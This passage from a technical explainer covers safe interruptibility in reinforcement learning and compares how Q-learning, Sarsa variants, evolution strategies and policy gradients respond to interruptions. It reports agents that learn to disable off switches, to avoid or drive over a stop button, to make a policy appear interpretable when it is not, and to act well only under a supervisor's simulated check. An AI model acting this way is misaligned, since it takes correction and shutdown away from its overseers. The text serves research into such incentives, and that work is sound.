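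### Why the interruptions drop out

The proof that Q-learning has the property relies on older results about when Q-learning finds the correct Q-values. Suppose every Q-value in the table is within d of its correct value. Then the highest Q-value in any state is also within d of the correct highest value. The update multiplies this highest value by γ, so the average target is within γd of the correct value. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough, the largest error shrinks to about γd, then γ²d, and so on. With γ = 0.5, an error of 2 becomes 1, then 0.5.

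Individual targets are noisy, because the same action can lead to different results. The learning rates therefore have to fall, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimate can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. A rate of 1/n on the nth update meets both conditions.

This argument holds no matter who chose the actions. Interruptions affect which entries the agent updates and how often, but not the values the entries move towards. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table converges to the correct values for a world without interruptions. If the agent also gradually stops acting at random, its own policy ends up picking the best action in every state.

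For Sarsa, the same argument works but leads to a different table. The value of the next state is now

θ I(s′) × (average Q-value under σ) + (1 − θ I(s′)) × (highest Q-value),

so the errors shrink towards the values of the interrupted behaviour. Sarsa learns perfectly well, in other words, and what it learns in the two-state example is to choose b. Safe Sarsa's formula contains no θ, and its table converges to the same values as Q-learning's.

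Langlois and Everitt later proved a more general theorem that covers all three rules. The table converges to the values consistent with whichever method supplies the next action for the update, provided such values exist and the agent keeps visiting every state and action. Their result for Q-learning also covers changes to the agent's actions that don't fit the formula for β, such as those made by a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

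Orseau and Armstrong extended the weaker property to an idealised planning agent. They left open whether every algorithm can have it, and gave methods that search directly for a good policy as an example of an uncertain case.

### Some interruptions have to fail

The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Agents normally do this by choosing an action at random now and then, but Langlois and Everitt point out that the condition applies to the actions actually carried out. If somebody always interrupts the robot at the edge of the dock and makes it back away, the robot never carries out its random choices, so backing away is the only action it gets to learn about there.

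This is why θ has to stay below 1. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that works. On the nth visit to a state, the agent chooses at random with probability c/√n, and a requested interruption fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of a random action that nobody overrides is then at least

(c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/n.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will try every action infinitely often. But the sum grows very slowly. With both constants set to 1 and an interruption requested on every visit, the agent takes about 9.8 uninterrupted random actions in 10,000 visits to a state. If the robot has ten actions, that is roughly one try each. Twenty uninterrupted random actions would take about 270 million visits.

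Over the same 10,000 visits, about 200 requested interruptions fail. In most of these cases, the robot takes the action it currently rates highest, so it learns little about the other actions.

A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable and the learning slower. With c′ = 0.01, only about two requests in 10,000 fail, but the expected number of uninterrupted random actions drops to 0.1. The designer can't simply make θ rise faster, because if the chance of failure were 1/n instead of 1/√n, the expected number of uninterrupted random actions in a state would stay below three however long the agent ran. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether some other approach would allow a faster rise.

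Other off-policy algorithms can be even more sensitive to interruptions. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* studies agents that wait until the end of a run and then average the total rewards, giving extra weight to runs that the interruptions have made rare. In its example, a run ends with a reward of −1 or −3, and the agent's own policy would produce each half the time, so the correct value is −2. An interruption forces the −3, but in run n the interruption fails to occur with probability 1/(n log n).

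Runs ending in −1 still happen infinitely often. But if the first one is run 1,000, it has a weight of about 6,900, while each earlier run has a weight of about 0.5. The estimate jumps to about −8.4 in one version of the algorithm and −1.1 in the other. Later runs ending in −1 cause more jumps, so the estimate never settles in either version. If interruptions fail with probability 1/log n instead, both versions converge. Q-learning doesn't need these weights, because it learns about one action at a time and the result of an action doesn't depend on who chose it.

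The drawbacks in practice depend on the operator. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the slow schedules guard against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and they expect that real applications could use faster ones. If people sometimes let the robot continue at the edge, and its recorded state doesn't include the button, the robot gets the missing experience from those visits without any failed interruptions.

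### When a failed interruption would do serious harm

At the loading dock, this is hard to accept because a robot that can only drive forward or back away would drive off the edge about five times in ten uninterrupted random actions. If driving forward meant hitting a pedestrian, no sensible person would run the experiment.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that some actions are unacceptable even at the start of training, yet an agent that learns purely from experience will avoid such an action only after it has tried it or something similar. The schedule also conflicts with current advice on safe design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", using mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning.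 A designer could move the random draw into a separate controller, since Q-learning needs to know only which action the agent carried out. But the design still wouldn't meet the definition, because a stop button that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail when an operator presses it.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply to a robot that breaks permanently when it falls.

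If the protection will stay in place permanently, the teacher can reasonably make the dangerous interruptions certain and accept the gap in the robot's knowledge. If it won't, the result may be the opposite of what the teacher wanted. The Q-value for driving off the edge stays at its initial value. If that is higher than the value of backing away, the robot will try to drive off every time, and nobody will notice until someone removes the protection.

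*Trial without Error* also gives a reason to keep the protection on. In the video game Pong, agents that were heavily penalized for a forbidden move, but not blocked from making it, never completely stopped making it. Their neural networks gradually lost what they had learned about the penalty, and the agents had to make the move again to relearn it.

If people already know that an action is catastrophic, the agent doesn't have to discover this for itself. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a procedure that blocks the action, leaves the agent in the same state and gives it an extremely low reward. The best policy would never have taken the action, so it remains the best. This works only if the supervisor blocks the right actions.

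An agent can try dangerous actions in a simulator without causing harm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats learning from a simulator as a separate and easier problem, because the agent can sample any action in any state and doesn't have to explore. But the simulator has to be accurate about the dangerous events that nobody wants to observe in reality. Saunders and colleagues add that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

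In Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017), when somebody presses the button, the robot's software switches to a virtual copy of its surroundings and continues the task there while the person moves the real robot to safety. Every real interruption can then take effect at once, and the agent records no loss of reward.

Returning control to the agent is the difficult part, because the real robot may now be far from its work. Riedl and Harrison let a copy of the agent, with its learning switched off, drive the robot back until it reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received. The learning agent stays in the simulation until then. The virtual task also has to be as hard as the real one, because the agent can learn to avoid the button if the virtual task is harder, or to seek the button if it is easier. Riedl and Harrison tested the idea only in simple grid worlds.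 A robot among people would need a simulator that can take over convincingly at any moment, which would be hard to build.

Recorded data are more promising for some interruptions than for others. Q-learning can learn from old accidents or from the actions of human drivers, so the robot doesn't have to repeat them. But *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) shows that the amount of data ordinary Q-learning needs grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data that covers the rarest combination of state and action. If the records omit a combination entirely, μ is zero and the paper's guarantee no longer applies.

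The proposed answer is pessimism, which means that at each update the agent subtracts a penalty from its estimate of an action's value in a given state. The penalty shrinks as the data include more records of that action in that state, and four times as many records halve it. An action with few records therefore gets a low estimate. Chen and colleagues explain that the data then need to cover only what the best policy does.

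Pessimism works in the loading dock example because the best policy never drives off the edge, and the robot can learn it without any records of falls. It fails in the rain example if somebody stops every trip as the robot reaches the door. The records then contain no completed trips, so a pessimistic robot will stay inside and sort boxes, which is the behaviour the teacher was trying to prevent. Pessimism is therefore suited to interruptions that block only bad actions, but safe interruptibility was meant to handle interruptions that block good ones too.

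### What the guarantee leaves out about early training

The definition only describes what happens as time goes to infinity, so an agent could avoid interruptions for its first million steps and still satisfy it. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize the early theory of Q-learning in general, because results that let the number of samples grow without limit give little guidance on how much data an agent needs.

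The 1/μ rule gives a rough estimate of how much more data the agent needs. An agent that tries two actions equally often devotes half its visits to each. Under the schedule with both constants at 1, the neglected action may get only five random tries in 10,000 visits, a share a thousand times smaller, so the agent might need about a thousand times as much data. This estimate is probably too low, because the rule assumes a fixed pattern of behaviour and here the share keeps shrinking. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest reusing stored experience to make up for some of the extra exploration.

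Interruptions are also least reliable at the start, when the agent knows least and most needs them. With both constants at 1, the agent acts randomly on its first visit to any state, and an interruption requested on that visit is certain to fail. A smaller c′ makes early interruptions more likely to succeed, but it hinders learning, as already described, and they are still less reliable than later ones.

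Even in the limit, the agent is only indifferent to the stop button, so it has no reason to protect it. If the shortest route to the boxes runs over the stop button's cable, the best uninterrupted policy is to drive over it, and a safely interruptible robot will learn to do so.

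## Choosing a learning algorithm

The proofs in the last section cover a supervisor who steps in because of where the agent is. Many supervisors instead react to what the agent is about to do, and many agents now learn by methods other than Q-learning and Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extended the theory to both cases, but they left policy gradients, an important family of methods, largely unexplained.

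### The policy the agent chooses and the policy it carries out

Their modified-action MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a rule P_A(a | π, s). It gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy. What the agent really does follows the empirical policy:

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

If nobody interferes, the two policies are the same. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are the special case in which P_A mixes the agent's policy with a fixed interruption policy.

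P_A takes the whole policy as its input, so it can describe a supervisor who reads the policy's probabilities, tests it in a simulator, or examines the activity inside a neural network before letting the agent proceed. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a worn motor or by rounding errors from compressing a policy to fit a small chip.

An agent that loses reward through such changes can respond in two ways. It can steer towards states where the changes happen less often, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it can alter its present action, or the policy itself, to avoid triggering a change. They call this an adversarial policy incentive, and their example is a policy that falsely appears easy to interpret. The word "adversarial" is a bit strong for some cases, such as a robot that slows down because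 its supervisor stops fast robots.

Researchers can find out which incentive an algorithm has by drawing a causal diagram and looking for two routes from the interference to the reward, one through the agent's policy and one that bypasses it. The agent has a reason to change its present action if the routes first meet at that action, and a reason to change where it ends up if they first meet at a later state.

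### Four objectives at the loading dock

An algorithm's objective is the condition its policy meets once learning has finished. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that all lead to the best policy in an ordinary MDP, but lead to different policies when somebody can change the agent's actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot first chooses between an aisle and the loading dock. In the aisle, it earns 1 and nobody interferes. At the dock, it can drive slowly and earn 2 or drive fast and earn 3, but a supervisor stops it whenever it proposes to drive fast, and it earns 0 when stopped. For simplicity, there is no discounting. The supervisor has missed a few fast runs, so the robot has had a chance to learn that they earn 3.

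Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest total reward, interruptions included. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards those that score well, without using information about the individual steps of a run. Such a method would send the robot to the dock and have it drive slowly, for a reward of 2. It can both steer the robot away from states and shape its present action. Such methods are comparatively rare because searching is much harder when it ignores the structure of the task.

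Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, values the next state by its highest Q-value. This calculation doesn't include P_A, so the solution cannot depend on it. The robot values the dock at 3, so every time it goes there, proposes to drive fast and is stopped. It receives a reward of 0 but has no incentive to avoid or prevent the interruption.

Virtual policy value instead averages over the agent's own policy π. It is the objective of Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa. It also omits P_A, and the robot again earns 0.

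Empirical policy value averages over π̇, the behaviour that actually occurs, as ordinary Sarsa does. At the dock, the robot compares what each action earns when carried out, 3 for driving fast and 2 for driving slowly, and proposes to drive fast. One step earlier, however, it values the dock at 0, because the supervisor stops it there. It therefore picks the aisle and earns 1. The robot learns to avoid the dock but never learns that driving slowly would have prevented the interruption.

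Empirical policy value may also have no solution. In an example from Langlois and Everitt's appendix, the agent can gain 2 and finish, lose 2 and finish, or gain 1 and choose again, with γ = 0.9. A supervisor forces the loss only if the policy is certain to choose again. If the policy has any chance of doing something else, choosing again is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should always do it. Once it always does, the value falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and finishing with 2 is better. No policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value under that same policy, so the proof that empirical Sarsa converges applies only to tasks where a solution exists.

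### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues had already tested some of this in 2017 with Off-Switch, the corridor and button described in the last section. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends.

Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour to the button adds four. An agent that skips the button earns 40 in half its runs and −100 in the other half, an average of −30, while an agent that presses it earns 36 every time. Pressing the button therefore maximises reward, even though the researchers did not want the agent to press it.

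Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents for a million steps, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not press it. They attributed the difference to A2C being on-policy and Rainbow being off-policy, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison could not establish the cause.

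In their second, cleaner test, Whisky-Gold, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks, 90% of its later choices become random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designer wants the agent to notice that the whisky will interfere with its actions. Rainbow drank the whisky. When the researchers replaced only its Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it walked around the flask.

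Langlois and Everitt then ran both tests, in slightly modified environments, on four simpler agents: Q-learning, virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES. In Off-Switch, they added a cell to hold interrupted agents, so that interruptions depended only on the agent's current state. They shrank the whisky grid from 6×3 cells to 4×2. Random steps do less harm in a small grid, so they biased the drunken steps away from the gold. After drinking, an agent that always tries to go right moves right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time.

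Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. The main text reports 15 training runs per agent and 10⁸ steps of training, but an appendix gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps.

These results record only which way each trained agent was more likely to move at its first real choice, so they leave out some variation. Virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling the switch rose again towards the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate. They used one in Off-Switch because agents trained with the shrinking rate that the theory requires were extremely slow to learn that a permanent interruption reduces reward. The experiments therefore support virtual Sarsa less strongly than the theory does.

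In a third environment, a supervisor used an imperfect simulation to check the agent's policy. Only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flawed reward outside it. Langlois and Everitt think that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable, even though they earn less reward, because an agent that ignores supervision misbehaves openly, which lets the designer see that the reward needs fixing.

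### Why "on-policy" is the wrong thing to check

Knowing that a method is on-policy isn't enough to predict how it responds to interruptions. Both forms of Sarsa and the evolution strategy are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa behaves like off-policy Q-learning, and the other form of Sarsa behaves differently from the evolution strategy at the loading dock. For methods that learn Q-values, a better guide is which action supplies the value of the next state.

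The label is no more reliable for newer off-policy methods. Soft actor-critic, a popular choice for robot control, learns from stored experience. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that intervenes in the agent's actions during training. The paper's convergence proof draws the next action from the mixture of the agent's behaviour and the interventions, which corresponds to empirical Sarsa. But the paper's loss function for the working algorithm draws it from the agent's own policy, which corresponds to virtual Sarsa.

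That mismatch may be harmless in their setting, because the proof assumes that the interventions improve on what the agent would have done. An off switch that reduces the agent's reward breaks that assumption. The version in the proof would then give the agent a reason to avoid the switch, while the version in the loss function would not. Predicting how an off-policy agent will respond to interruptions therefore requires reading the update rule itself.

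### Choosing which changes the agent should notice

No algorithm in the 2021 comparison behaved well in both tests. The theory predicts this, because in the model both the off switch and the whisky replace the action the agent chose. An algorithm either takes account of such replacements or doesn't. The designer wants it to ignore the off switch and avoid the whisky, but nothing in the reward expresses that.

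Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can choose which interruptions the agent learns to avoid by choosing which action the software records. Suppose the software records each step after the agent drinks the whisky under the action the agent proposed. The whisky's interference then becomes part of how the world responds, and a Q-learning agent learns that "right" usually fails to move it to the right when it is drunk. The value of the state after drinking falls, so the agent learns to walk around the flask. The same agent can still ignore the off switch if the software records the switch's interruptions under the action carried out.

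This works only if the software knows which kind of interference occurred and the interference depends only on the state and the action the agent chose there. If a supervisor at the dock bases the decision to interfere on how the robot would behave in the aisle, the same action chosen in the same state can lead to different results at different times, which a table of Q-values for states and actions can't represent.

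As with the rain, the choice depends on whether the interference will last. A permanent safety controller will stay in place, so the robot should learn to plan around it. At the dock, recording the proposed action would teach Q-learning that driving fast earns 0 and driving slowly earns 2, so the robot would slow down. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves more generally that an agent trained with a safety controller as part of its environment converges to the best policy that respects the safety limits, provided the controller prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible. The paper also cites earlier studies in which a policy unaware of such a controller could keep attempting unsafe actions, much as the Q-learning robot keeps proposing to drive fast.

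### What policy gradients do with an interruption

Policy-gradient methods are now standard for training language models and many robots. They don't pick the action with the highest Q-value. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in proportion to

Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make action aₜ more likely. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was after that action than the agent's average outcome from that state. Many methods estimate this average with a second network, called a critic. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, A2C adds a critic, and PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

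Suppose the warehouse robot in the rain is equally likely to choose sorting, which earns 0.6, or going out, which the interruptions reduce to 0.5. Its average is 0.55, so sorting has an advantage of +0.05 and going out has one of −0.05, and each update makes the robot a little more likely to stay in. A training procedure can give no credit or blame to the step the person forces, as Conrad and colleagues did with their aircraft. But the person steps in only once the robot is in the yard, so the earlier decision to go out still gets the blame for the lost box.

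Ma and colleagues derive the general formula for the gradient. The interruption policy does not depend on the agent's parameters, so only the steps that the agent controlled contribute terms to the gradient. But the advantages on those steps still include the reward lost to later interruptions. If interruptions depend only on the state, the update therefore points towards a higher total reward, with the effects of interruptions included. A policy-gradient method then moves in small steps towards maximising reward, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid the places where people interrupt. A2C's use of the button is consistent with this.

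How the procedure treats the forced step matters more if the supervisor reacts to the agent's proposals. Suppose the robot at the dock proposes to drive fast, the supervisor stops it, and the procedure assigns the resulting 0 to the proposal. Driving fast becomes less likely, so the robot can learn to prevent the interruption by slowing down, as well as to avoid it by staying away from the dock. But if the robot initially proposes to drive fast 90% of the time, the dock is worth only 0.2 on average, compared with 1 for the aisle. The robot may then almost stop visiting the dock before it has learned to slow down there.

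Assigning the result to the action carried out causes a different problem. The formula makes a larger update each time a rare action occurs, to make up for its rarity. If the policy would choose to stop 1% of the time and a supervisor forces a stop every time, the update towards or away from stopping is a hundred times too large. Krasowski and colleagues recommended using the executed action only for off-policy methods because of this kind of mismatch. PPO's limit on each update limits the damage but does not remove the bias.

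Policy gradients do not always maximise reward, however. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE and other algorithms on a single choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with interference that favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Over 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the option worth −1 and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the option worth 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the options worth 1 and 0 and got the lowest average reward, −0.54.

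The paper leaves a precise explanation to future work, but the policy-gradient formula shows part of the reason. It gives credit to single actions and has no term for how changing the policy's probabilities changes the interference. An evolution strategy compares whole policies, so it accounts for this effect automatically. A policy-gradient agent therefore has a direct incentive to avoid a supervisor who watches states or actions, but its response to one who inspects the whole policy is much less predictable.

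The timing of interruptions also affects what the agent learns. Conrad and colleagues drew the start and length of each training override at random, regardless of what the aircraft was doing. Their critic learned from the interrupted flights, but overrides were equally likely everywhere in the sky, so the aircraft had no area to avoid. It could only try to arrive before the override began. Random timing is an easy precaution when the teacher controls the interruptions, but it doesn't help when a person has to step in at a particular moment, such as when the agent reaches the edge of the dock.

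### Newer methods and the missing test

Leike and colleagues listed policy gradients among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible. They cited Orseau and Armstrong, who had proved only that Sarsa is not safely interruptible and left the question open for methods that search directly for a policy. The calculation with the rain supports Leike and colleagues' claim for the ordinary form of policy gradients. Little recent work appears to test this directly, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the off-switch experiment with a modern policy-gradient agent.

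The closest recent work is on safety controllers, where researchers usually want the agent to adapt to the controller. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy with PPO while a controller replaces unsafe actions. It attributes the results to the actions the policy proposed and counts the rewards from runs with the controller on, which the paper says "lets the policy adapt to interventions". This is sensible if the controller will stay on permanently. If a human supervisor took the controller's place under the same settings, the policy would have the same reason to adapt to the human.

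Some robot-learning methods instead use a critic to estimate the value of an action, then nudge the policy towards actions that the critic rates slightly higher. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains why a hard override can block this. If a controller turns any speed above 10 km/h into a full stop, proposals of 12 and 13 km/h have the same result, so a small nudge makes no difference and the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes a gradual transition between the policy and the safe behaviour. A teacher who wants the agent to ignore interruptions might want this effect, although the override removes the learning signal only at the forced step.

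*SmoothRL* (2026) trains robots that keep moving while they compute their next actions. It likewise separates the action the policy outputs from the one the robot executes. Its critic evaluates the executed action, as Q-learning requires, and runs in which a person intervened are added directly to the training data. Whether the robot learns to avoid the person still depends on which action is used to calculate the value of the next state.

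Virtual Sarsa's idea also suggests a repair for policy gradients. When somebody picks the robot up in the yard, the teacher could treat the trip as cut short and use the critic's estimate of the yard's value in place of the missing rewards. If the critic has learned from uninterrupted steps only, that estimate will be 1, and going out will be worth 1 again. The repair requires enough dry trips to train the critic, and rain must not be more likely on trips that would have gone badly anyway. It looks sound for small problems with a separate entry for each state, but nobody seems to have proved that it works, or tested it, for the large networks used in practice.

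For now, a teacher who uses PPO or A2C should expect the agent to adapt to interruptions that depend on its behaviour. The table below applies to interruptions that reduce the agent's reward. If interruptions increase the reward instead, an agent that would otherwise avoid them has a reason to seek them.

| Algorithm family | Avoids places where interruptions happen? | Changes its present action to prevent one? | Basis |
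|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning that records the action carried out | No | No | Proof and experiments |
| Q-learning that records the proposed action | Yes | Yes | Follows from the model if the interruption depends only on the state and the proposal |
| Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa) | No | No | Proof; experiments, with some unstable runs |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | Yes | No | Proof where a solution exists; experiments |
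| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Follows from the objective; experiments |
| Policy gradients such as A2C and PPO | Yes | Yes, if the proposed action gets the credit | Calculation; one off-switch test, of A2C |
| Soft actor-critic and similar methods | Only if the next state's value includes interruptions | Little, if a hard override blocks the update | Calculation; no off-switch test |

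## Using interruptions to teach

A robot that ignores every interruption also ignores people who are trying to correct it. If somebody stops the warehouse robot because it is about to drive off the loading dock, rather than because of the rain, they want it to change its behaviour. An algorithm that leaves interruptions out of its Q-values would not learn from that correction.

The robot can learn from what the person did after taking over, from the fact that the person took over, or from both.

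### Copying the person's actions

The simplest way for a robot to learn from people is behaviour cloning. The teacher records demonstrations and trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation. Luo and colleagues explain in their review of self-improving robots that small errors compound, because a gripper that drifts slightly off its object may reach a position that no demonstration covers.

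*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the learner then trains on these labels together with the earlier data. The paper tested this on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. In theory, the total error of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the run, while DAgger's grows only in proportion to the length.

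When DAgger is used for driving, a person has to give the correct steering angle while the policy is steering, which is awkward. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the controls then seem to lag, which probably makes the labels worse, and that leaving the expert without full control can be unsafe. In their version, the person watches, takes over completely when necessary, and then hands back control. The policy learns from the person's actions during the override. HG-DAgger worked better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

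At the loading dock, HG-DAgger would collect many examples of a person backing the robot away from the edge. The robot would learn to back away, but it might keep driving up to the edge, because nothing in the data marks the approach as a mistake. It would also learn the person's bad habits.

### Learning from the fact of being stopped

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it would do better to learn not to get that close.

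Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each interruption and 0 to every other step. Suppose the warehouse robot's current policy takes it to the edge of the dock, where somebody interrupts it. With γ = 0.9, the last action before the interruption is worth −1, the one before it −0.9, and the one ten steps earlier about −0.35. The robot therefore has a reason to turn away long before it reaches the edge. Even Q-learning would learn to avoid such interruptions, because the penalty is now part of the reward.

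RLIF needs a person who can tell when the task is going badly, even if that person can't do it well. The simulated experts in its experiments separated these skills, using one policy to choose corrective actions and a separate value function to decide when to step in. If the value function rated the expert's action better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, the expert stepped in with a probability of about 95%. Otherwise, the probability was about 5%.

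In a simulated walking task, one expert scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is very good. Trained with this expert, HG-DAgger scored 12 and RLIF scored 103. When the interruptions came at random moments instead, RLIF scored only 19, so it had learned mostly from when the expert chose to interrupt. The result was less clear in a hopping task, where RLIF still averaged 75 with random interruptions from a poor expert, though scores varied widely between runs.

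With a person supervising, RLIF trained a real robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes. Luo, Dong and colleagues also proved that RLIF's worst-case guarantee is at least as good as DAgger's, but only if the expert's interruptions follow the model above. When they made the simulated expert's judgement less accurate, RLIF learned worse policies.

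### Judging corrections by a separate reward

A robot can also learn from corrections without assuming that the person was right or that the robot was wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) took this approach with HIL-SERL, the system they built in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Before training the robot, they teach an image classifier to recognise when the task is complete, using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, whether the person or the robot was in control.

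HIL-SERL has two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training, and takes half of every training batch from each. A person's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. The robot therefore trains on corrections more often than on its own attempts, but it keeps only the behavior that helps it earn the reward.

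RLIF and HIL-SERL use the same underlying algorithm, a relative of soft actor-critic called RLPD. In HIL-SERL's loss function, the value of the next state depends on what the robot's own policy would do there, as in virtual Sarsa. The robot therefore has no direct incentive to avoid or seek a takeover. RLIF gives it an incentive to avoid takeovers by penalizing them in the reward.

HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task in its main comparison, including inserting memory cards and assembling a car dashboard, mostly within one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged about 50%. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a successor, also shapes the critic's estimates around the actions the person chose.

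The drawback is that somebody has to build the classifier. RLIF avoids this work, but it leaves the robot to infer the whole task from the moments when people step in.

### Why the lander can hover for ever

Pronovost and colleagues' simulated lander, described earlier, learned to avoid emergency stops by staying away from the ground. This fully solved the problem the algorithm was given, because hovering and landing avoid the stops equally well.

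A simpler, hypothetical lander starts in the air and has three possible actions. It can hover in place, descend gently and stay on the ground for good, or drop, which makes the supervisor hit the emergency stop. Each stop reduces the reward by 1 and nothing else affects it, so dropping earns −1, while hovering and landing both earn 0. The agent therefore gets good evidence against dropping but none about whether to land.

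To show how general this problem is, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state. Early steps count for more, as they do in the return:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

Here P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step accounts for 10% of the total and all later steps for 90%.

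The intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions, where φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in when the agent takes action a in state s. For the last column of the table, suppose that the true task, which the agent cannot see, gives a reward of 1 for every step standing on the ground and −1 for every step as a wreck.

| Policy | Occupancy | Intervention rate | True reward, averaged over this time |
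|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 10% descending gently, 90% standing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hover | 100% hovering | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | 10% dropping, 90% wrecked | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The wreck appears in the table although the supervisor stops the lander first, because occupancy describes where a policy would lead if nobody interfered.

The three policies are the corners of a triangle, and policies that mix the three behaviours fill in the rest of it. For example, a lander that hovers on ten out of eleven steps and descends gently on the other lies exactly halfway between "hover" and "land". With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat faces in many dimensions.

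Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum of the occupancies, it changes linearly along any straight line through this shape. The policies with the lowest rate therefore make up a whole face, which may be a corner, an edge, or something larger. In the example, it is the edge from "hover" to "land". Every policy on that edge avoids interruptions perfectly, so training longer or collecting more interruptions of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

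An action can be off this face even if the supervisor never interrupts it. Suppose the lander picks up so much speed at a great height that it can no longer slow down in time. The supervisor doesn't interrupt it at that height, but a later interruption has become unavoidable, so no policy on the face would let it gain that much speed there.

### How much a pattern of interruptions teaches

Some supervisors leave the agent with less choice than others. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's, the face shrinks to a single point, and an agent that avoids interruptions must do the task correctly. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the agent can still do almost anything else.

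Pronovost and colleagues call this property informativeness: how far a pattern of interruptions narrows down what the agent should do. They measure it by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face,

largest value of Σ [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] × r*(s, a),

where d and d′ are two occupancies on the face, r* is the true reward, and the sum runs over all states and actions. A smaller number means more informative interruptions. For the simple lander, the number is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Without any supervision, it would be 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8, so the stops have taught the agent half of what it needed to know. A supervisor who also stopped the lander for hovering would bring the number down to 0.

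If the number is at most ε, every policy that avoids interruptions is within ε of the best such policy. That would be a useful guarantee, but the teacher normally can't calculate the number without the true reward. If the teacher could write that reward down, the agent would have less need to learn from interruptions.

Pronovost and colleagues proved that no rule for breaking ties between policies suits every task, whether the algorithm prefers policies that move around, ones that finish quickly, or some other kind.

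Suppose the face contains at least two occupancies and the rule picks one of them, d₁. Any other occupancy in the face, d₂, must have a different share from d₁ for some action in some state. If d₂'s share is larger, a task can give a reward of 1 for that action in that state and 0 for everything else. If d₂'s share is smaller, the task can give a reward of −1 instead of 1. Either way, d₂ gets more reward than d₁, by exactly the difference between their shares, so the rule has picked the wrong policy for that task.

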